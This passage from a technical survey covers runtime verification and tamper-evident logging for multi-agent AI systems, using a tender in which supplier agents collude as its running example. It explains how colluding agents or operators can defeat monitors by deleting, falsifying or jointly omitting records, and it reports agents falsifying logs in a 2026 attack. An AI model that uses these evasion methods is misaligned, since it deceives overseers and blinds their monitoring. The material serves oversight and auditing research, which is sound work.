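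Formula rewriting fails if even one monitor stops sending messages. In the example with overlapping sessions, B's monitor sends its only copy of the rule to C's monitor. If C's monitor discards the formula and sends nothing back, no monitor holds the rule, so the verdict stays "undecided" forever. Two honest suppliers would produce the same verdict, because no finite trace can show that an "always" rule is satisfied.

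Causal Past Logic has a similar weakness, depending on how the rule is written. The theorem assumes that each receiver gets the rows the sender attached. If C's operator deletes B's row, C's monitor has no event from B, so P_B(*priced*) becomes false and ¬P_B(*priced*) becomes true. C's bid then appears to obey the independence rule. The code-review guard, by contrast, requires positive evidence of a pass, so deleting the TestRunner's row blocks the merge.

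*On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) works out how much redundancy is needed when up to t monitors may send false reports and nobody knows which ones. Someone outside the system who collects the monitors' verdicts needs t + 1 matching ones, because t faulty monitors could produce t matching false verdicts. The reliable monitors must also be able to reconstruct everything that happened, which requires at least 2t + 1 monitors to observe each event. Even if t of those send false reports or none at all, t + 1 correct reports remain, which is more than the faulty monitors could produce for an invented event. If monitors can crash but never send false reports, t + 1 observers per event and a single verdict are enough.

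The tender falls far short of this.

| Event | Parties that observe it |
|---|---|
| B fixes its price | B |
| B writes the file to D | B and D |
| C downloads the file | C and D |
| C bids | C and M |

With even one lying monitor, every event would need three witnesses. With two colluding suppliers, every event would need five, but the tender has only four parties. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a related problem in Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to blockchains. A rotating leader chooses which nodes' observations go into a report, and a security analysis they cite found that a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace.

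These thresholds also assume that the events are authentic, for example because the system signs them, so a monitor can give false reports only about what it observed. A supplier that runs its own agent, log and monitor could falsify the record before any monitor reads it.

However, the thresholds are for cases where any monitor might be lying. An investigator of the tender has better information, because D and M have less to gain from rigging it. If both are honest, at least one of them reliably recorded each event in the table except the pricing. They can show that B's account wrote a file, that C's account downloaded it, and that C bid. They cannot show that C received the file before it sent its bid, because only C's log contains that order. C's bid could have been in transit during the download. That is plausible if D served the file 0.30 seconds before M received the bid, as their clocks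 suggest, but it would not be if the gap were an hour.

It therefore seems best for D and M to check the independence rule and to require positive evidence, as the code-review guard does. Before accepting a bid, M could require a statement from D that the bidder has not downloaded a rival's file. M should get this statement directly from D after the bid arrives. If C could deliver it, C could supply an old statement from before the download, which is the same problem as the late test failure.

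## Verdicts when events or whole logs are missing

D's statement that C has not downloaded a rival's file is only as reliable as D's log. If D's logging software crashed for a second while C was fetching the file, D could make that statement in good faith and still be wrong. A monitor therefore has to distinguish events that didn't happen from events that went unrecorded.

### How records go missing

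| Kind of loss | Example in the tender | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Random drops | D's logging software is overloaded and loses some entries | A skipped number, if D numbers its entries |
| Sampling | C's deployer keeps one tool call in ten to save money | A known rate, but no sign of which calls are missing |
| Log starts late or stops early | C's deployer stops recording before C bids | An intact stretch, with unknown events before or after it |
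| Missing participant | D keeps no log or will not share it | Only the other parties' records of dealing with D |
| Missing fields | D logs a download but not the account | An entry that fits several different events |

Sampling is much less likely to preserve a whole chain of events than any single event in it. If every operator independently keeps one event in ten, all six events from B's pricing to C's bid survive in only one tender in a million. Operators can avoid this by keeping or discarding whole traces, but they need a shared trace identifier to do so.

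*Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022) uses "gap" for a point where the monitor knows that an event occurred but not which one. A gap can also be partial, with only the sender, receiver or content of a message unknown. Numbered entries make gaps easy to find. If D's log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, exactly one entry is missing. But numbering cannot show that a log stopped too early, because nothing follows the last entry. To detect that, the software would have to write an entry at regular intervals confirming that it is still running.

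### Which verdicts survive a loss

A verdict of "violated" on the independence rule holds even when other records are missing, because neither newly found records nor later events can undo a violation. A verdict of "satisfied" could be wrong, since one missing download could complete a chain that violates the rule.

The risk is reversed for rules that require something to have happened. Suppose an agent must get approval before it makes a payment. If the agent got approval but the log has no record of it, a monitor that treats the log as complete will wrongly flag the agent. If the log contains the approval, that payment obeyed the rule no matter what else is missing.

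*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes an algorithm by Joshi and colleagues that determines in advance whether a monitor can soundly check a given temporal-logic rule despite a temporary loss of events. If it can, the algorithm also constructs the monitor.

### Verdicts that hold for every completion

When events or logs are missing, a cautious monitor can consider every completion, meaning every full history that could have left the surviving records. As with legal orders of events, it reports "violated" or "satisfied" only if that verdict holds for every completion, and "undecided" otherwise.

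New records can only eliminate completions, so they may turn "undecided" into a final verdict but never reverse a final verdict. The verdict also depends on what the investigator assumes could be missing. There are few completions to consider if D's log lacks one numbered entry, but no limit to what the log might have contained if all of it is missing. A model of how the system works can narrow the possibilities. Ancona and colleagues cite work by Cimatti and colleagues that uses such models as assumptions about unobserved behaviour.

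Listing completions is often impractical, so some monitors instead use three truth values: true, false and unknown. When it is unknown whether C downloaded the file, the statement "C downloaded the file and C bid" is false if C did not bid and unknown if C did.

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) applies three truth values to a version of metric temporal logic. Each component timestamps its observations with its own clock and sends them to the monitors over unreliable channels. Components can crash, and messages can arrive out of order. An earlier version, *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017), points out that a previous completeness result by Basin and colleagues assumed that every message eventually arrives.

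If D crashes before reporting the download, this kind of monitor reaches no verdict on the independence rule but can still reach one on the deadline rule, which needs only M's log. The 2019 paper describes its algorithms as sound and complete with respect to the three-valued logic and the monitor's partial knowledge, so the monitor can still miss violations that were never reported to it.

Three-valued calculation can also be more cautious than necessary. Suppose C's log shows that C transferred a file through D before bidding, but the direction field is missing. If the rules forbid both uploads and downloads before bidding, C broke them either way. But a monitor that evaluates "C uploaded" and "C downloaded" separately gets "unknown" for each, and therefore "unknown" for "C uploaded or downloaded". One remedy is to specify which facts the monitor cannot distinguish, as in a method by Ferrando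 and colleagues that Ancona and colleagues summarise.

### Testing fragments against a permitted interaction

Another approach is to model everything the participants may do and check whether the surviving logs could be pieces of a permitted run. Mahe, Bannour and colleagues (2024) do this in *Efficient Interaction-Based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems with Lifeline Removal*, both for logs that stop too early and for participants with no log at all. They treat the two cases the same way, since a missing log is one that stopped before its first event.

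The algorithm replays the logs in the model:

1. It takes the next event from one of the logs and checks whether the model allows that event now. If so, it removes the event from the log and advances the model.
2. When a log runs out, the algorithm deletes that participant's remaining actions from the model, so that other participants no longer have to wait for them.
3. If some sequence of these steps empties every log, the test passes. If none does, it fails.

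The deletion in step 2 is necessary because C may have logged receiving a message whose sending is missing from D's log, and the replay would otherwise get stuck waiting for D. *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* defines the deletion as replacing each of the participant's actions with an empty one, and notes that participants can be removed in any order with the same result.

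Mahe and colleagues prove that the test passes exactly when there is a single permitted run in which every participant's part begins with that participant's log. Checking each log separately is not enough. Suppose M may award the contract to B or to C, but not to both. M's log shows that it sent one award, and B's and C's logs each show that the award was received. Each log fits some permitted run, but no single permitted run produces all three.

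*Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2024) also allows logs to start late. Its algorithm can add events that the model permits before a log starts and after it ends, but not in the middle. Because a model with loops could generate added events forever, the algorithm limits how many it adds and resets the count whenever it matches a real event. It returns "pass" or "inconclusive" but never "fail", since a higher limit might have produced a match.

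To compare the two tests, suppose that suppliers may download files from D only after bidding. C, however, downloaded before bidding.

| What remains of C's log | Logs may stop early | Logs may also start late |
|---|---|---|
| Download, bid | Fail | Inconclusive |
| Download | Fail | Pass |
| Bid | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing | Pass | Pass |

The second row shows that the verdict depends on what we assume is missing. An honest supplier that bid before it started logging would also have a log containing only a download, so the first test would wrongly fail it.

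The check fails when no permitted run fits the records, so a failure supports a verdict of "violated" if the assumption about losses is correct. A pass means only that at least one permitted run fits, which is why Mahe and colleagues call their second method optimistic. They acknowledge that a violation may have occurred in an unobserved part. An investigator should therefore treat a pass on incomplete logs as "undecided".

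The researchers tested the first method on 100 randomly generated models, each with five participants and six kinds of message. They generated permitted traces, cut them short, and then damaged the shortened traces in three ways, which produced 115,564 cases for the timing test. The basic algorithm exceeded the three-second limit on 397 cases. It finished all of them once the researchers made it skip redundant orders of events and abandon a search as soon as any single log could no longer fit. The general problem is NP-hard, so some larger cases could still take very long.

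Many of the damaged traces still fitted the models:

| Damage | Share that still passed |
|---|---|
| Adding a random event | 11% |
| Swapping two events in one log | 72% |
| Swapping in the same participant's log from another run | 97% |

These rates come from random models, so they do not indicate how often the test would miss a violation in a real tender, but they do show that a pass can be weak evidence that no violation occurred. The models contain the names of messages but not their contents, and Mahe and colleagues expect that including contents would expose more of the mismatched logs. In the tender, the file's hash would serve as the content.

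The method for late starts recognised all 7,996 fragments from one fairly sequential model. With a more complex model and longer traces, it recognised most fragments but returned "inconclusive" for a few valid ones. A larger search budget can fix such cases, but the search may grow exponentially.

### Filling gaps with probabilities

A monitor can estimate what probably happened, rather than only what could have happened. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, 90% of messages are routine pings, 5% are orders to go at maximum speed, 3% are orders to stop and 2% are orders to slow down. If one message is missing, the rover is probably still meant to act autonomously. But if the next message is "keep", the missing one cannot have been a ping, because "keep" is permitted only after Earth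 has taken control.

The monitor keeps a list of possible states, each with a probability and the events that led to it. When there is a gap, the monitor adds one state for every event that could fill it, then removes the states that later observations contradict. The 2026 version distinguishes which state the system is probably in now from how probable a particular sequence of events is, including the unobserved ones.

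The 2022 version divides this work among several monitors. If one monitor narrows a gap to a single event, it sends the result to the others, which can then discard any possibilities that conflict with it. In simulations where every event was a gap, the smallest saving cut the time from 6.6 seconds to 1.3, and the largest cut it from 1,727 seconds to 2.9. The tests measured speed rather than accuracy, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on a real system.

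The method assumes that each gap represents exactly one missing event and that all monitors detect the gap at the same time. Ancona and colleagues call the simultaneous detection requirement a serious limitation. The one-event assumption fits a missing entry in a numbered log but not the absence of D's whole log.

A bigger problem for detecting collusion is that the monitor fills gaps only with permitted events. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a protocol that allows only the message *a*. The monitor fills every gap with an *a*, so it never detects a missing *b* if only *a*s follow. They suggest discarding explanations whose probability falls below a threshold, which would reveal some violations sooner. But an unusual, permitted run could then lose all its explanations, and the monitor would report a violation that never happened.

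An investigator could add forbidden events to the model, but would then need to estimate how often suppliers collude, which is hard. Using frequencies from ordinary tenders instead would make almost any gap look innocent. These probabilities therefore seem more useful for choosing which tenders to examine than for accusing a particular supplier.

Extra observations that take little work to collect may help more than better guesses about the missing events. Ancona and colleagues mention a method by Kalajdzic and colleagues that sometimes checks part of a program's state at the end of a gap. D could do something similar by keeping a running count of each account's downloads, even when it does not log every download. If C's count is the same before and after a gap, C downloaded nothing during it.

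### Removing records from the tender

The following table applies the every-completion standard to the original tender, removing different records each time.

| Missing records | Independence rule | Deadline rule for C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Violated | Satisfied |
| D's log | Violated, if the hashes match and the file came from B | Satisfied |
| D's log and C's download (c1) | Undecided | Satisfied |
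| B's log | Undecided, unless the file contains B's price | Satisfied |
| C's log | Undecided | Satisfied |
| M's log | Violated | Undecided |

Without D's log, the investigator can still match B's write to C's download if B and C both recorded the hash 9f3c. She then has to rule out a common source, such as a blank form from M. If the file contains B's own price, a common source is unlikely, and C could not have obtained the file before B set that price.

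If C's download is also missing, the surviving records show only that B wrote a file and that C bid. They are consistent with a completion in which D served the file to C before the bid, and with one in which C never opened it. The verdict should therefore be "undecided" rather than "satisfied".

When B's log is missing, D can show that B's account wrote the file but not that B had already set its price. A copy of the file could settle this, but a hash alone could not. When C's log is missing, nothing shows whether C received the file before sending its bid. Losing M's log leaves the chain from b1 to c2 intact but removes the closing time that the deadline rule needs.

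The investigator could change the verdict from "undecided" to "satisfied" only with evidence that the relevant logs are complete. A complete log from D with no download by C would rule out a transfer through D, but not one through another service.

### Estimating how complete a log is

An investigator can estimate the completeness of one log by sampling events from another. Suppose C's log contains 900 file transfers through D. The investigator picks n = 100 at random and looks for each in D's log, using the file hash, account and approximate time. If 95 turn up, the estimated share of these transfers present in D's log is p = 0.95.

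The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for this share, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is about 89% to 98%. The sample must be random because losses often come in bursts, so a hundred consecutive transfers might all fall within an outage or all miss it.

The figure reflects errors in matching as well as gaps in recording. Mismatched hashes make the log look less complete than it is, and false matches make it look more complete.

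A sample from C's log also cannot include transfers that both C and D failed to record. If the two logs lose events independently, their overlap gives an estimate of the total. Suppose C's log has 900 transfers, D's has 950, and 855 appear in both. The estimated total is 900 × 950 / 855 = 1,000. The two logs together contain 995 different transfers, so about five are missing from both. If a network failure affected both companies, the losses would not be independent and this estimate would be too low.

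Even when logs are 95% complete, many chains of events have gaps. If each of the six events from b1 to c2 has an independent 95% chance of being in the logs, all six are there only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Matching hashes makes D's two events unnecessary, so only four events are needed and the chance of having them all rises to 81% (0.95⁴). Any account of merged logs, including the logs from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, is easier to assess if it gives completeness separately for each kind of event.

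The more complete a log is, the more strongly a missing record also suggests that the event didn't happen. Suppose an investigator initially thinks C is as likely as not to have downloaded B's file. D's log records a random 95% of downloads and shows none by C. The probability that C downloaded the file falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or about 5%.

This calculation fails if someone removes records deliberately. If an accomplice at D would have deleted the record of any download by C, the log would show none whether or not C downloaded anything, so the probability stays at 50%. Deleting one transfer out of 10,000 leaves the log 99.99% complete, and a random sample of 100 transfers from an intact counterpart log would have only a 1% chance of including the deleted one. If C deletes its own record too, sampling either log cannot detect the loss.

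An investigator who suspects deletion should therefore start from the log of a party with no stake in the tender, such as a network provider. It also makes sense to check every connection in the hours before C's bid, because a random sample would probably miss the one that matters.

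## Records that are false, edited or withheld

An operator that wants to hide a file transfer can delete the record later, write a false one at the time, or never write one. Agents that write their own records can do the same, and agents falsified some records during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

A log can therefore offer three separate guarantees. Integrity means that nobody has changed or deleted a record since its author wrote it. C's log loses its integrity if C's operator deletes the entry for the download (c1) after the tender closes. Accuracy means that each record was true when its author wrote it. C's log is inaccurate if C's software logs the download as a different file. Completeness means that the author left nothing out. C's log is incomplete if the software never logs downloads from D, even if every entry is true and unaltered.

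A log that nobody has edited can still be incomplete or false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the software that runs an agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain, a common way to reveal later edits, and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check, as they should have, because nobody had changed them after they were written.

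Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected some of the model's replies, for example because they contained several tool calls at once. It recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

| Technique | Integrity | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that only the operator holds | No, because the operator can rebuild it | No | No |
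| Hash chain or tree with published hashes | Yes, up to the last published hash | No | No |
| Receipts signed by sender and receiver | Yes, for that message | Only that the message passed between them | Only if one of the two is honest |
| Replay of a log by witnesses | Only with published or exchanged hashes | Catches outputs that the inputs cannot explain | No |
| Hardware proof of which program ran | Only for data the program protects | Only if the program records accurately | Only for actions that pass through it |
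| Recorder independent of both agents | Only with published or exchanged hashes | Yes, for what it observes | Yes, for actions that must pass through it |

### Hash chains and trees

In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If D's operator edits d1, its hash no longer matches the copy in d2. But the operator can recompute every later hash, so the chain offers little protection against its own operator unless someone else holds a recent hash.

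In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last entry, which has no successor. They also built alternative logs that were consistent from a chosen point onward. These passed every internal check, and only a comparison with previously published hashes exposed them.

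Checking one entry against a hash chain can require going through millions of others. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put the hashes in a tree instead. Each event has a hash at the bottom, each node above holds a hash of the two below it, and the root at the top depends on every event. To prove that an event is in the log, the operator supplies only the hashes that branch off the path from that event to the root. For a log of 80 million events, the proof took 3 kilobytes, while a chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

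The operator also has to prove that the log has only grown. Suppose D publishes a signed root, called a commitment, after three events and again after seven. D then gives the auditor five hashes: one covering events 1 and 2, one each for events 3 and 4, one covering events 5 and 6, and one for event 7. The auditor can recompute the old root by treating everything after event 3 as empty, and the new root by using all five hashes. If both match the commitments, the first three events are the same in both versions.

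### Different logs for different auditors

D could keep two logs, showing C the one that includes d2 and the auditor the one that omits it. Each log would pass every check on its own. Crosby and Wallach prevent this by having clients pass each commitment to auditors as soon as they receive it. If two commitments come from different versions of the log, D cannot produce a proof that connects them. C also cannot help D rewrite the log later, because the auditors already have the commitment. The method needs at least one honest auditor, and some auditor has to check every commitment.

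D could instead publish its commitments where everyone sees the same ones. Storing them on D's own append-only system would not be enough, because auditors would still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain to publish hashes of logged events. They estimate that one hash per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an operator would have up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before the hash is published. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log.

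The advantage of a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. In the tender, M sets the rules and could require everyone to use a particular log, which would probably be cheaper.

### Receipts from both ends of a message

Signed receipts connect two parties' logs. When B writes its file to D, B attaches a signed statement that entry b2 is in its log, and D replies with a signed statement that entry d1 is in its own. If either party later removes its entry, the other can produce the signed statement. Receipts also protect agents from false accusations, because D cannot prove that C requested a file unless D has C's signature on the request.

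*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which only the receiving service signs the receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to the log. Each receipt was 467 bytes.

Sello protects owners from their own agents and from the companies that run those agents. But in a collusion case the owner may be a suspect, and an investigator would need the owner's key to read the receipts. The log could also return only some of the matching receipts and still pass every check. Figuera says no services had adopted Sello at the time of writing.

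Optional receipts are of little use against colluders. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes tests in which the software rejected all 700 altered cases that still had valid signatures. But when receipts were optional, it accepted 100 cases with a missing receipt.

### PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) combines hash chains and receipts with replay so that participants who do not trust each other can check each other's behaviour. Each participant, or node, has several other nodes as witnesses.

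1. Each node keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives and its program's other inputs and outputs. It also saves the program's state from time to time.
2. With every message, the sender signs the hash of its log entry, and the receiver does the same in its acknowledgement. An entry for a received message must include the sender's signature, so a node cannot invent messages from honest nodes.
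3. Nodes forward the signatures they collect to the signer's witnesses. The witnesses request the log entries that the signatures cover, and if the signatures do not all fit one chain, the node has kept more than one version of its log.
4. Each witness starts a reference copy of the node's program from a saved state, gives it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged ones. A difference proves that the node is faulty.
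5. If a node does not hand over its log or acknowledge a message, the witnesses mark it as suspected until it does. Silence is not proof, because a slow network can look the same.
6. Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it themselves.

Suppose D changes the price in B's file before serving it to C. D's log must include both the original file, because B holds a receipt for it, and the altered file, because C has D's signature on it. When a witness replays D's program, the program returns the original file instead of the altered one, which exposes D.

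PeerReview assumes that programs are deterministic (the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs). It also assumes that messages between honest nodes eventually arrive, that signing keys belong to fixed identities, and that witnesses have the reference program. For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses must be honest. Under these assumptions, no honest node is ever exposed, and every fault that affects an honest node eventually leads to the exposure or lasting suspicion of either the node that caused it or an accomplice.

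The witnesses check whether a node followed its reference program, not whether it followed the rules of the tender. C can therefore download rivals' files and still pass if its reference program does the same. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors can check the log directly against a formal specification where one exists, as a monitor for the independence rule would. Replay also cannot show whether an outside input, such as a weather station's wind report, was true.

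On 2007 hardware, signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request. With two witnesses per file server, maximum throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. In an email system, five witnesses raised each node's traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

### Replaying a language model

A mismatch on replay doesn't prove a fault when the agent runs on a language model, because the model usually picks each word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution. PeerReview handles ordinary random numbers by saving the seed that generates them. Saving the seed can help with a language model too, but the witness also needs the same model version, settings and prompt. Even then, small rounding differences between machines can change one word and everything after it. If the model is available only on its developer's servers,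 an outside witness cannot replay it independently.

Leaving the model out of the replay may be more practical. PeerReview lets designers choose which parts of a system to check, so C's log could record each model reply as an input. A witness could then replay the software around the model and check that C made the tool calls in those replies. The model developer could check the replies against its own records. In the GPT-5.5 runs by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' copy byte for byte.

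Attested execution uses hardware instead of replay. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, runs a program and issues signed proof of which program it ran. According to *Agent-OSI* (2026), this typically adds a small, nearly constant delay to each call. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but they take orders of magnitude longer than running the neural network.

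*VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that neither approach, nor having several parties rerun the computation, is sufficient for agents that use a model through a developer's servers. Trusted hardware would generally require the developer to change how it serves the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that random outputs, large memory needs and replies sent piece by piece make the engineering difficult. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a different method, SVIP, which uses a model's internal states to show that a particular model produced a particular output.

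*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proof of which program ran is useful only to someone who knows what that program does. C could prove that it ran a certain program without revealing that the program was written to collude. Attesting the recorder therefore seems more useful than attesting the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway through which an agent calls its tools, so that outsiders could check that the operator had not disabled logging, but they have not yet built this.

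### Omissions that both sides agree on

Comparing two parties' records exposes a lie only if the records disagree. Colluding agents can make sure that they don't.

| What the parties leave out | What contradicts them |
|---|---|
| C leaves out its download | D's record of serving the file |
| D leaves out the write and the download | B's and C's records |
| B and C both leave out the exchange | Only D's records |
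| B, C and D all leave it out | Nothing |
| B sends the file directly to C, and both leave it out | Nothing |

When B and C both omit the exchange from their logs, their logs agree with each other and contradict D's. An investigator who trusted the majority would believe the colluders. D can settle the dispute if it kept B's and C's signed requests, which it could not have forged. Without signatures, the investigator cannot tell from the three logs alone which account is true.

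*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that better protection of the suspects' own logs cannot solve this problem. B and C may never have exchanged a file, or they may have exchanged one and both left it out of their logs. If no independent record differs between these two histories, a sound checker can only answer "undecided", just as when records go missing by accident. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they verify equally well in both histories. The proof is about one audited party, but it also applies to B and C if they are treated as a single party.

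Haeberlen and colleagues describe a similar case. In a simple protocol for sharing resources, one node requests more before releasing what it already has, and an accomplice grants the request. A third node sees only the grant, which looks legitimate, so it cannot expose the first node unless the accomplice cooperates. Haeberlen and colleagues consider faults that no honest node can observe to be of little practical relevance, because the faulty nodes behave correctly as far as everyone else can tell.

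This reasoning does not apply to collusion. M receives two bids that honest suppliers could have sent, but the buyer may still pay too much. The harm comes from messages that are individually valid, so B and C can cause it even if they look correct to everyone else.

Reading the logs more carefully does not help much either. Dai and colleagues gave readers 115 logs with one careful alteration each, along with the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

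The researchers then compared logs with a second record, made outside the harness, of what the harness exchanged with the model and did on the computer. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. In a separate set of runs, it found 109 of 115 alterations. These tests involved one falsified log and an intact second record, so they do not show how well the method works when both are falsified.

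### Which events need an independent recorder

A recorder that neither supplier controls needs to log every event that could carry information between them, including direct messages, reads and writes of shared files, and calls to outside tools that could pass it on. It should also log bids, because the independence rule depends on whether C received the file before bidding. A gateway carrying all of C's traffic could record the file's arrival and the bid on one clock.

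D and M can each record part of this. The developer of C's model may also have useful records. If C put B's file into a prompt, those records could contain B's price even after D deleted its log. This works only if C uses an outside developer that still has the prompts.

Shared credentials can also make it unclear who took an action in an independent record. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. It is unclear who sent the fourth because a person may have used the same account.

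Few agent systems have such a recorder. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 at the earliest. But Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

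A recorder shared by both agents can put their events in order without comparing clocks. But one outage or one dishonest employee can leave both sides of an exchange missing from its log. If a software company runs both agents and their recorder, the recorder is not independent of either agent.

**If someone compromises the recorder,** they still can't change entries covered by earlier commitments without being detected. New entries, and any the recorder had not yet committed to, are unreliable. In the tender, B and C would have a strong reason to bribe someone at D, so a second recorder should belong to a different company, such as a network provider.

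Without an independent recorder, clean logs from B and C cannot establish that they followed the independence rule, so the verdict should be "undecided". M could avoid this outcome by accepting bids only from agents whose outside traffic passes through a gateway that neither supplier runs. M could also reject a bid that lacks required receipts, without having to show that anyone colluded.

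## Checking logs that their owners will not share

A gateway that records all of C's outside traffic would also record much that C's owner wants to keep private. An agent's log may contain customers' personal data, which privacy law restricts operators from sharing. C's prompts could reveal how its owner calculates prices, and its tool calls could expose passwords or weak points in its systems. Lawyers may also advise against handing over anything that could be used against the company in court. *Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that wants to show auditors that it follows the rules without revealing its trading algorithms.

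Competitors can break competition law just by exchanging current or planned prices. If B and C swapped full logs to prove their innocence before bidding closed, each would learn the other's price, which the independence rule is meant to prevent. The logs therefore have to go to someone who does not compete with either supplier, or stay encrypted.

### What the law requires in 2026

The EU AI Act (2024) sets general duties to keep logs from high-risk AI systems, but they do not apply yet. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control. Article 26 requires companies that deploy these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and these duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

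Even then, a marketplace or a rival bidder will have no right to a provider's logs under Article 21, which lets a competent authority obtain them on a reasoned request. The Act's list of high-risk uses also does not mention pricing a commercial bid, so B and C could well fall outside these duties.

US securities law already requires competing firms to submit records to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers must report an order whether a person or an AI agent decided to place it, but they don't have to report the agent's prompts or reasoning.

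### Three ways to check the logs

| Arrangement | Who sees the raw records | Cross-agent rules it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector | The collector and authorised regulators, for everyone | Any rule about the reported fields, including patterns across many tenders |
| Disclosure after an incident | Investigators, for the incident | Any rule that the surviving logs can settle, but only in cases that someone suspects |
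| Computation on encrypted data | Only each log's owner | Rules fixed in advance that depend on structured fields |

### A collector for competing firms

Before the CAT, US regulators had several audit trails. *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes combining them as slow and prone to error. Records could be linked only if they shared "key fields", and some sources had none in common or none specific enough to match records. An investigator who lacks both a trace identifier and a file hash has the same difficulty linking records from the tender.

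In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, to design a single audit trail. It approved their plan in 2016, and they reported full implementation in July 2024. The trail must record each order from inception through routing, cancellation, modification or execution, as FINRA explains in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026).

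The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes how the CAT joins firms' reports. Every firm that handles an order reports its events with an order identifier. The CAT connects these identifiers in a "daisy chain" and gives the chain one ID. Under the original plan, it had to check the reports, link them provisionally and notify firms of errors by noon on the day after the trade. Regulators get the corrected and linked data at 8 a.m. on the fifth day.

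The 2016 plan also initially capped the share of reported events with errors at 5%. The cap applies to faulty reports rather than failed links, but one faulty report can break a chain.

FINRA's Rule 6820 requires brokers to keep the clocks that timestamp electronic orders within 0.05 seconds of the US national standard, so two compliant brokers' clocks can differ by up to 0.10 seconds. C and D could not both have met this standard, because their records of the file transfer imply a larger difference. If C and M had met it, the 0.30-second gap between C's bid and M's closing would have been enough to show whether the deadline rule was followed, even without M's record of receiving the bid (m1).

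In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, later cut to $188 million, and Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million. Much of the overrun came from trading volume. Under the 2016 plan, the CAT was expected to handle about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it handled 154 trillion events in 2024. Cloud fees that year were $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events.

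The firms have also fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. An interim model splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

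The SEC changed the system several times in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Lets the exchanges and FINRA stop collecting names, addresses and birth years of individual US customers |
| January 2026 | Ends the reporting of names, addresses and birth dates for all customers, and requires the deletion of those already reported |
| March 2026 | Ends the daily provisional order IDs, except when the SEC requests them, and approves other savings |
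| April 2026 | Opens a review that asks, among other things, whether regulators need the CAT |
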